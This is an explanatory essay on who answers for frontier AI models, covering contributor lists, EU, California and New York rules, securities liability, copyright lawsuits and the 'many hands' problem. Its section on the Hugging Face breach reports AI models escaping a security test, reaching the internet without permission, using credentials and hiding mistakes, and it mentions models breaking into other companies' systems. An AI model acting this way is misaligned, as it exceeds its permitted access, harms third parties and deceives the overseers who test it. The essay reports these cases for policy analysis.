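Companies could publish these disclosures in separate documents. Partnership on AI considers regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers the main readers of model and system cards. It expects civil society and labour groups to rely more on sustainability and responsible AI reports. So a system card may not be the best place for data workers' wages, as long as the company publishes them somewhere.

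Starting from the audience has problems, though, because the company usually decides who its readers are and what they need, and it could choose readers who won't ask for much. Data workers are especially easy to overlook, since they don't buy the model or invest in the company.

Readers also use information in ways nobody planned. They can see from GPT-4's contributor list that more than half of the model's safety evaluators had also worked on making it safe, which is presumably not why OpenAI published the list. A company that included only what it considered material might well have left out those names. Outsiders can also rearrange detailed information for a new audience. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns AI companies' model cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the safety evidence.

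Partnership on AI's warning about clutter is more convincing for a report's main text than for its appendices. Investors can easily skip a contributor list at the back, and publishing the list takes almost no extra work once somebody has compiled it. The company could name the responsible executives at the front and describe everyone else's work at the back.

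## Who answers in law for a frontier model and its report?

Companies can decide whether to name the people responsible for a model, because legal duties fall mostly on the company. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Google is the provider of Gemini 2.5. The 3,295 people listed in the model's report have no duties under the Act, and Google would have the same duties if it had named nobody.

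### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most providers must keep technical documentation, and all must publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

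The EU's *Code of Practice* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The Code includes a model documentation form, with fields for the model's architecture, size, training method, data, computing power and energy use. OpenAI withheld most of this in its GPT-4 report. The form also asks how the company selected its data and what resources it used to annotate them, so it partly covers data work. But the public doesn't see the completed form. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it, and companies that build products on the model can get a shorter version. OpenAI has customers request documentation through an online form. The only name the documentation form requires is the provider's legal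 name.

The public gets the training-data summary instead. Under the Commission's template, a provider lists the main public datasets it used, its crawlers and the websites from which it collected the most content. It must say whether it licensed any data but need not name the licensors. The summary also gives contact details for the provider and, if the provider is based outside the EU, its EU representative.

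The Code comes closest to individual responsibility in a commitment about systemic risk. Each company that signs has to assign four tasks:

1. overseeing how the company handles these risks, which a committee of the board could do;
2. managing the risks and the response to serious incidents, which would usually fall to the executives in charge of research or products;
3. supporting and monitoring that work, preferably under an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products;
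4. checking that the arrangements work, which an internal auditor could do.

The company describes this division of labour in the safety framework it sends to the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore find out which executive is supposed to manage a risk. Readers couldn't learn this from any of OpenAI's contributor lists. But the Code deals with posts rather than named people, and companies don't have to publish the full framework.

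Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, as The Next Web reported. The Commission can also make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, and the Act sets none for its executives or engineers.

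### What California and New York require

California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier AI safety, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Its effective date is January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar but takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

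Illinois has since passed a comparable law, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) discusses alongside the other two. All three could be short-lived, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026).

The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that trains its models more efficiently could stay below the compute threshold with a model as capable as those the laws cover.

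A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An unsigned system card can serve as this report. The developer must also give "a natural person" a way to communicate with it, but no particular person has to reply, so a shared mailbox would do.

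New York also requires each large developer to give the state the names of three contacts. They have to receive officials' questions, a much smaller duty than answering for the model. The state will publish a list of developers but leave out the contacts' details.

Developers must also tell New York who owns them. A private company has to list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least 50%. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it probably no longer has any owners to list, though American securities rules make large shareholdings public anyway.

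Both states receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers normally have to send a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports are exempt from public-records laws. The public will get only annual reports with combined, anonymised information about the incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

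| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| What is published | A training-data summary | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| What only regulators see | Model documentation, full safety frameworks and incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same, plus the contacts' details |
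| Who must be named | The provider and any EU representative | The developer | The developer, its large owners and three contacts |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who pays the penalty | The provider | The large developer | The large developer |

### False statements and broken promises

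Both state laws forbid developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how the developers manage that risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The prohibition would therefore not cover Meta's presentation of Llama 4's score on LMArena, however misleading it was.

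Anthropic's August 2026 sentence about the speed of its research is a harder case. The sentence was misleading and concerned a threshold in the company's safety policy, but Anthropic could reply that its best estimate was just below a factor of two.

Under SB 53, a company can also face a penalty for breaking promises in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks OpenAI may have done this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group couldn't find them. The group can't sue OpenAI under the law, because only California's attorney general can seek the penalty.

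New York's attorney general will have the same role, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue. It also leaves a developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor", such as a customer or a vendor, was responsible for the harm.

### Which employees can report a problem?

SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. A developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

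These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow scope to late amendments. If the law had existed when OpenAI built GPT-4, it would probably have covered many of the 24 people listed under safety evaluations but not most of the 36 listed under data, even if one of them had found something dangerous in the training set. The protections also don't cover vendors' staff, who aren't the developer's employees.

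Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report illegal conduct. SB 53 itself protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects people who report illegal or dangerous practices, including former employees and many independent contractors. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. On paper, the directive gives data workers the best protection, although it may not help those in Kenya or Colombia.

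### Safety officers and committees

Some companies created posts for safety decisions before any law required them to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The officer also handles reports that the company has broken the policy and tells the board about serious cases.

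This arrangement identifies two people who can approve a release, but Kaplan also helps to lead the research he is supposed to restrain. The Code's preference for a monitor who doesn't run research or products addresses this problem. Anthropic publishes its conclusions and much of its reasoning in system cards and risk reports, but readers can't tell from them whether Kaplan ever disagreed with Dario Amodei.

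OpenAI divides the work between its Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the group's members as safety leaders from across the company.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the board committee's chair in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general stated that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish the committee's decisions, though it reports some of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations in system cards, without the members' names or votes.

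SB 53 can give such positions some legal force. If a company promises in its published framework that a particular officer will approve each release, and then releases a model without that approval, the attorney general can seek a penalty, which the company would pay rather than the officer.

### What does a stock-market listing add?

Securities law, by contrast, can make individuals liable for what a company tells investors. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it offered 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion. For this offering, it had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

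The Securities Act of 1933 requires signatures on this document from the company, its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its chief accounting officer and a majority of its directors. If the document contains an important false statement, or leaves out something that makes it misleading, investors can sue:

- the company;
- everyone who signed;
- every director, including those who didn't sign;
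- the banks that underwrote the offering;
- experts, such as auditors, who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of the document, but only for that part.

Investors don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The individuals can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statements, but the company can't use this defense.

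The law required Amodei to sign as chief executive, but not the Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone who built or tested the models. The rule for experts most resembles a scientific byline, because the expert consents to being named and becomes liable for a specific piece of work. An outside evaluator could take on the same liability if it agreed to be named in a filing as the author of a safety assessment.

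The signatories and directors can be personally liable if Anthropic's November 10 statement about its threshold for AI-accelerated research was false or misleading. The August risk report did not expose them to this liability. The November statement rested partly on a forecast. Companies normally have some legal protection for forecasts, but the statutory protection doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

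Calling a statement an opinion wouldn't necessarily protect a company either. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the opinion's basis. If Anthropic had copied its August sentence into the filing but left out its private view that it might already have passed a factor of two, investors would have had a much stronger argument than a member of the public has under SB 53.

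Shareholders who sue would still need to have lost money. Their damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price, and Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above that price on December 4. Someone who sold at a loss during the first week could have a claim if the filing was misleading, but someone who was injured by a model and owned no shares could not bring this kind of claim. When such cases settle, the company and its insurers usually pay, so even the people who signed the filing rarely lose their own money.

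Now that Anthropic is public, its chief executive and chief financial officer also have to certify its annual and quarterly reports, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime.

Investors can sue for securities fraud over other public statements, possibly including system cards, but they then have to show intent or recklessness. They also have to show that the defendant "made" the statement. In a 2011 case about the fund manager Janus, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, and that attributing a statement to someone is strong evidence that they made it. A corporate byline is therefore evidence that the company made the statement, and it helps protect employees who drafted the text without having the final say.

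### Who let the Hugging Face test continue?

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach is a good test of how much a company discloses about a decision that went wrong. OpenAI had received warnings weeks before the July break-in, which happened during a security evaluation. This is how it identifies the people involved at the main points:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom OpenAI identifies |
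|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Staff noticed that a model had reached the internet without permission | "An internal team" |
| June 27 | Staff investigated an alert, and the evaluation continued | "On-call response staff" |
| July 5 | Staff found a serious compromise and took the affected service offline | "Incident responders" |
| July 7 | Security evaluations resumed | Nobody |

OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that they "decided" this. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the staff had the authority to decide or whether somebody else took their advice. If somebody else did, OpenAI doesn't identify that person, even by job title.

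The outside review, a 91-page analysis of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, didn't fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The advice on June 27 came before that period.

There may have been nobody at OpenAI who clearly had the final say. OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause an activity and who can approve resuming it. It also acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand in early July how significant the models' behaviour was. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

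That rule is more useful to an outsider than the name of the engineer on call that night. OpenAI could also have published the job title of whoever can overrule the on-call staff, which would be useful too and would not expose a junior employee to public blame.

OpenAI created a broader process for disclosing incidents in September. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents at the same time and called its earlier disclosures too ad hoc.

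### Do the rules reach an unreleased model?

OpenAI attributes most of the breach to a research model that it never intended to release. This matters in the EU because, as cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out, Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The duty to report serious incidents also starts only at that point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

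There are several arguments against OpenAI being exempt:

- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI didn't mean to test anything on Hugging Face, but the effects there were real.
- Some lawyers think that using a model inside a company can bring it under the Act, unless its sole purpose is scientific research.
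- The Act's preamble asks providers of the riskiest models to manage risks throughout a model's life, which suggests that their duties begin before release.
- A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The Next Web called it OpenAI's flagship that month. If it was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for unreleased models wouldn't obviously cover it.

The last argument looks the strongest because it doesn't require a broad reading of the exemption. But the breach happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which gives OpenAI another possible defence.

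California's SB 53 covers risks from internal models, but a "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the breach fell outside the law and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked for a stronger law after the breach.

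### Current investigations and a lawsuit

The Commission may soon have to decide how far the AI Act reaches. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies' systems. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had not yet opened formal investigations but could do so that month. The companies would pay any fines.

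The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also mentions a US investigation. The entry is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the investigation's status.

Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Their allegations remained unproven in early December.

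The nonprofits are suing the companies under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite as evidence company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. To sue under the state's unfair competition law, a private organisation has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time spent responding to a practice can count, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement. They would still have to convince a judge that building a dangerous model is an unfair business practice, and that a court should stop it.

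## Does naming contributors make anyone accountable?

Regulators and plaintiffs can pursue an AI company whether or not it has published a list of contributors. Journalists have used these lists to write profiles, and policy researchers have used them to trace careers. Lawyers have also questioned some of the people credited on GPT-3.

### The people on the Kimi K3 list

On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download, with a technical report that lists the contributors at the end. Four days later, a technology site published Leiphone's article *谁在训练 Kimi K3* ("Who is training Kimi K3"), in which two journalists counted 401 names and collected what they could find about the contributors.

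The first five profiles cover three co-founders, the vice-president of engineering and He Weiran, who heads the team that runs the finished model for users. These people already had public careers. Wu Yuxin, for example, had helped create Detectron2, a widely used program for finding objects in images, before he co-founded Moonshot.

Leiphone acknowledges that the K3 report doesn't say how individuals divided the work, but still connects several of K3's advances with He's team because He co-wrote an earlier paper on Mooncake, a system for storing and reusing a model's calculations. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is a signed research paper on a narrow subject, while the K3 list shows only that He was one of 401 people.

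The list also has more names than Moonshot has employees, if Leiphone is right that the company employs a little over 300 people. The extra names may be interns, former staff or outside collaborators, or the headcount may be out of date.

The article is admiring. It divides Moonshot's $31.5 billion valuation by the number of staff, which gives about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) per person. The profiles cover people's achievements rather than decisions they might have to defend.

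### Tracing DeepSeek's researchers

Zegart and Johnston (2025) used DeepSeek's author lists to study where China's AI talent comes from. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published by the Hoover Institution, they searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers and found data on 211. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent some time at an American one. Zegart and Johnston concluded that export controls alone can't protect America's lead, because China now trains its own researchers.

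Author lists also make it possible to trace how DeepSeek gave credit across its papers. The company's first paper named 53 people from its annotation, business, compliance and design teams without counting them as authors. Forty of them were listed as authors on at least one later paper.

Some of the careers look wrong, though, probably because OpenAlex has mixed up people who share a name. Fifteen of the researchers supposedly held American posts in 2025, at places including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which would be odd for people who had just built a Chinese language model. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and ran an investment fund there before founding DeepSeek.

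These errors may even make the main conclusion too cautious, since a false match with a Boston hospital hides a career spent entirely in China. A false biography is a bigger problem for the person it describes. DeepSeek could prevent most of these errors by printing each author's ORCID, a number that identifies one researcher.

An update from the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 people. The median number of citations per researcher had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers had quickly cited DeepSeek's own work. Being listed on these papers therefore benefits a researcher, but nobody listed had to explain anything as a result of the study.

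### Do recruiters use the lists?

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg had spent months compiling a list of AI researchers he wanted to hire for Meta. *Wired* then published his memo announcing eleven recruits, which listed models that most of them had worked on. It described Jack Rae, for instance, as the technical lead for pretraining Gemini. Rae is also one of the eight people OpenAI credited with looking for leaked test questions in GPT-4's training data. Anyone with questions about that search would now have found him at Meta, his second employer since OpenAI.

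The memo is good evidence that employers care who did what on a model, but it doesn't show that they find people through contributor lists. Companies can instead ask their own staff, since AI researchers tend to know one another. Leiphone reported that Moonshot hired more than 100 people in a year through employee recommendations.

There is also little public evidence that companies withhold names to prevent poaching. That would be a sensible reason to do so, and OpenAI stopped describing contributors' jobs while competition for staff was growing. But a shorter list also saves work, and companies rarely explain why they change the format.

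### The GPT-3 authors who had to testify

Copyright lawsuits have been a more serious test of a contributor list. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on two collections of books, which its paper calls Books1 and Books2 without explaining where they came from. A group of authors sued, alleging that OpenAI had taken books from LibGen, a pirate library. Before a US trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath in a deposition.

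The plaintiffs wanted to question Ben Mann, Alec Radford and Dario Amodei, among others. The GPT-3 paper credits Mann and Radford with the training data and Amodei with leading the research, so a reader would have picked the same three. Gülen (2025) reports in *Alec Radford leaves OpenAI and now he's being pulled into a lawsuit* that all three had left OpenAI by the time Radford received his subpoena on February 25, 2025.

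Mann's lawyers argued in *Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash Plaintiffs' Third-Party Deposition Subpoena* (Kramer, Scott and Malone, 2025) that he should not have to testify because he was "but one member of a team" and had left OpenAI four years earlier. They said he had passed on what he knew in a memo and several meetings, and they named six colleagues from that time who still worked there. His only relevant document was a photo of a whiteboard. He also had a full-time job, two small children and a gravely ill relative. The judge ordered him to testify anyway because he had firsthand knowledge, and he did so on March 3.

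As part of his defence, Amodei played down his role by pointing out that he was one of 31 authors, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Saveri, Zirpoli and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Non-Party Dario Amodei's Opposition*. They replied that OpenAI had identified him in sworn written answers as someone with relevant knowledge, and that it had deleted its copies of both datasets after he left, which made former employees' memories more important. On March 4 a judge ordered Amodei to testify for six hours, according to Law360's *In re Motion to Compel Compliance with Non-Party Subpoenas* (2025).

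A reader could have found the right people from the contribution statement, but it didn't require them to answer questions. The plaintiffs relied on OpenAI's sworn answers, and the judges could compel testimony.

A description of someone's role can still matter if it comes early enough. In GPT-4's contributor list, Katie Mayer is one of six senior people with no job description. By February 2025 the plaintiffs had learned from OpenAI's documents that she had managed a team called "Microsoft". They asked the judge to make her a custodian, a person whose files the company has to search. The judge refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Discovery Dispute* (2025), because the case already had 28 other custodians and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Mayer had anything the others lacked. The judge added that their argument might have been enough at an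 earlier stage. A few words about her job in the 2023 list could have prompted the plaintiffs to ask in time.

Lawyers also seek files from people whom a research paper would leave out. Bloomberg Government's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* (2025) reports that authors suing OpenAI asked for the files of Jack Clark, Daniela Amodei and Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content. Of the three, only Clark is an author of the GPT-3 paper.

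A court can get an explanation from a company without a list of contributors. Under the federal rules, a company that has to testify must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person to answer. OpenAI chose an employee, Vinnie Monaco, for three topics related to an internal "Project Giraffe" and to regurgitation, which is when a model repeats its training text. In April 2026, a magistrate judge in New York found that he was not sufficiently prepared (Wang, 2026, *Opinion and Order*). She also found that the pattern of objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and she granted the plaintiffs' request for more evidence. Monaco had to answer the questions, but the judge described the witness as "OpenAI, the deponent".

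Companies also usually pay if they lose or settle a lawsuit. In June 2025, authors suing Anthropic alleged in *Motion to Compel Production of Anthropic Founder Records* (2025) that Mann and Amodei had led OpenAI's downloading of pirated books, and that Anthropic later used the same library. Anthropic agreed that September to settle the case, in which neither founder was a defendant, for $1.5 billion.

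### What the record shows about Suchir Balaji

OpenAI listed Suchir Balaji among the 36 people who worked on data for GPT-4. His parents later sued San Francisco, and in the lawsuit they described him as "integral" to OpenAI's efforts to gather and organise that data, as quoted in KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death*. He left the company in August 2024. In October he told the *New York Times* that he thought OpenAI had broken copyright law, and he published an essay arguing that ChatGPT's use of its training data didn't look like fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying.

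The *Times* was already suing OpenAI, and the two sides were arguing over custodians, the people whose files would be searched. On October 31 Wang (2024) ordered OpenAI to report how many documents a search of the disputed custodians' files would find. On November 18 the newspaper's lawyers asked for four more custodians, including Balaji, whom they expected to have "unique and relevant documents". Legal Dive reports that they had already asked for eight others, among them Ilya Sutskever. Such a request doesn't accuse custodians of anything or require them to testify, though Balaji had told the Associated Press he would "try to testify", according to Futurism.

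On November 26 police found Balaji, who was 26, dead in his apartment. The authorities ruled his death a suicide (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025, *San Francisco police report officially rules OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death suicide*), but his parents dispute this. Nothing on record connects his death with the contributor list or the court filing.

OpenAI's list let readers confirm that Balaji, who criticised the company's use of data, had worked on its data. It doesn't show which decisions he had a say in. The newspaper's lawyers didn't need the list to find him, because he had given the newspaper an interview a month earlier.

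### Can employees decide where their names appear?

Balaji had left OpenAI before he criticised it in public. Current employees may need their employer's permission to sign something critical, as a dispute at Google showed in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who had led the work on datasheets for datasets, was then co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. She wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from web text. In November a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

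Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she didn't resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper had ignored relevant research and that the authors had given the company too little time to review it.

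The paper came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with four names in the byline. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead. According to a note, seven people did the work, but some had to remove their names because of their employer.

A company can reasonably check what its staff publish, and Dean's criticism of the paper may have been partly right. But removing the names wouldn't have corrected any errors. It took credit away from people who had earned it and made it harder for readers to question them. The reviewers whose objections started the dispute stayed anonymous, so the authors couldn't question them either.

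Fortune (2024) describes similar pressure at OpenAI, where Sam Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

A named employee may not be free to answer questions, either. Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing their vested shares if they ever criticised the company. OpenAI released former employees from these terms in May 2024, and two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, raised the practice with Altman later that year. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on the GPT-4 list, and other former employees published an open letter asking for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. The NZ Herald reported that several current employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. Those employees may well have been named on OpenAI's own reports.

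### Many hands and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson asked whether each person had helped to cause the outcome, and whether they had acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the easier solutions of blaming whoever is in charge, which lets off subordinates who knew better, and blaming everyone equally, which ignores how much their contributions differed. A good contributor list helps only with the question of cause. It can show that someone ran a test, but not what they knew about the result or whether they could have refused.

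In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers, testers and the managers who dismissed early warnings all played a part. She thought computing made the problem worse because people accept bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and because companies own software but refuse liability for it.

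Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Their taking the blame protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot abruptly handed them control.

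In a model report, the employee named next to the task that went wrong is the person most likely to be blamed for a failure they had little control over. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach identified the people involved only by descriptions such as "on-call response staff", which at least protected them from that blame.

AI-written work creates a related difficulty. A scientist who submits a model's criticisms of a colleague's paper is formally responsible for them but may be unable to defend them. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) proposes that institutions identify which decisions need a particular person who can explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome and correct any mistakes. Ye argues that records of who or what contributed can be useful evidence but can't settle who is responsible, and the same is true of a contributor list.

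### The case for names and the case against

Credit is the best reason to name people, because it can help their careers without a court or regulator getting involved. Listing their roles also helps readers find people with relevant knowledge, as the GPT-3 case shows.

People may also take more care if their names will appear on the result, though this depends on the circumstances. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. An engineer who expects to be one of 401 names and to face no questions has little reason to take more care.

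Contributors' power to keep their names off a paper is also weaker than it sounds. An anonymous writer claimed to have asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 report, but nobody outside the company heard about it until the writer posted on a forum.

However, publishing names can expose people to harassment. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat and advised staff to take off their badges when they left the building, *Wired* reported. There is no evidence that the person behind the threat used a contributor list. But when employees are advised to hide where they work, their employer has a good reason to ask them before publishing their names.

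Long lists can also give people an excuse. Someone on a list of 3,295 could make Amodei's "one of 31 authors" argument much more convincingly.

Even when a paper has only a few authors, they may never be asked about its claims. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine learning has no mechanism for dealing with papers whose promised benefits never appear. One of their examples is a 2014 paper claiming that facial recognition was "closely approaching human-level performance". They contrast such claims with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty face match. The 2014 paper's four authors weren't responsible for that arrest, and the software may have had nothing to do with their work. But it was nobody's job to ask them after publication whether their claim had held up outside the laboratory.

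Kou and colleagues expect some researchers to object that they aren't trained to judge social effects. That may be true, but those researchers could leave out claims about such effects.

The definition of accountability is a useful test for all these cases.

| Case | Who had to explain | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 profiles | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Study of DeepSeek's authors | Nobody | Nobody | None |
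| Books in GPT-3's training data | Mann and Amodei | The plaintiffs' lawyers, under oath | Penalties for refusing or lying |
| ChatGPT's copying of training text | OpenAI, through a witness it chose | The plaintiffs' lawyers, under oath | Further questioning and possibly costs |
| The 2020 dispute at Google | Gebru | Her managers | Losing her job |

Named authors had to explain themselves in two of these cases, but a contributor list wasn't the reason in either. Gebru's case also shows that strong accountability to an employer can make it harder for employees to inform the public.

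### One false claim, signed in three ways

Suppose a company announces that its new model answered 850 of the 1,000 questions in a medical test correctly, a score of 85%. The company also says it searched the training data for leaked questions and found none. In fact, 300 had leaked. The model got 290 of those right, and 560 of the other 700, so it scored 80% on questions it hadn't seen.

Varga, a junior engineer, found the leak two days before the launch and told Holm, who led the evaluation team. Holm decided there was no time to change the announcement. A hospital that bought the model later ran its own test, got about 80%, and asked why.

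With a full role list, the hospital finds Varga and five other people under "contamination checks", and Holm under "evaluation lead". It writes to Varga, whose contract forbids a reply. When the story becomes public, strangers online blame Varga because the leak was in Varga's area and the list doesn't show that Varga reported it. The list is much more useful if the hospital sues, because its lawyers know whose messages to request, and those messages would clear Varga.

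With a **corporate byline**, the hospital writes to a shared mailbox. Varga is safe from strangers but gets no credit for finding the leak. The company may well answer, because it could lose a customer or face a claim over the sales contract. A patient who asked the same question would have much less power. The company might discipline Holm, but nobody outside the company would know whether it had.

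With a **named approving officer**, the announcement includes the sentence "Holm reviewed the search for leaked questions and approved these results." The hospital now has the right person to ask. Holm can't blame Varga without explaining why the results went out anyway, or claim ignorance without admitting that the review never happened. Knowing this beforehand, Holm might have found time to correct the score.

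However, the approving officer's signature means little if Holm had no power to delay the announcement. If the chief executive would have overruled any objection, Holm is just a more senior person to blame for a decision someone else controlled. The company could also tell Holm not to reply to the hospital.

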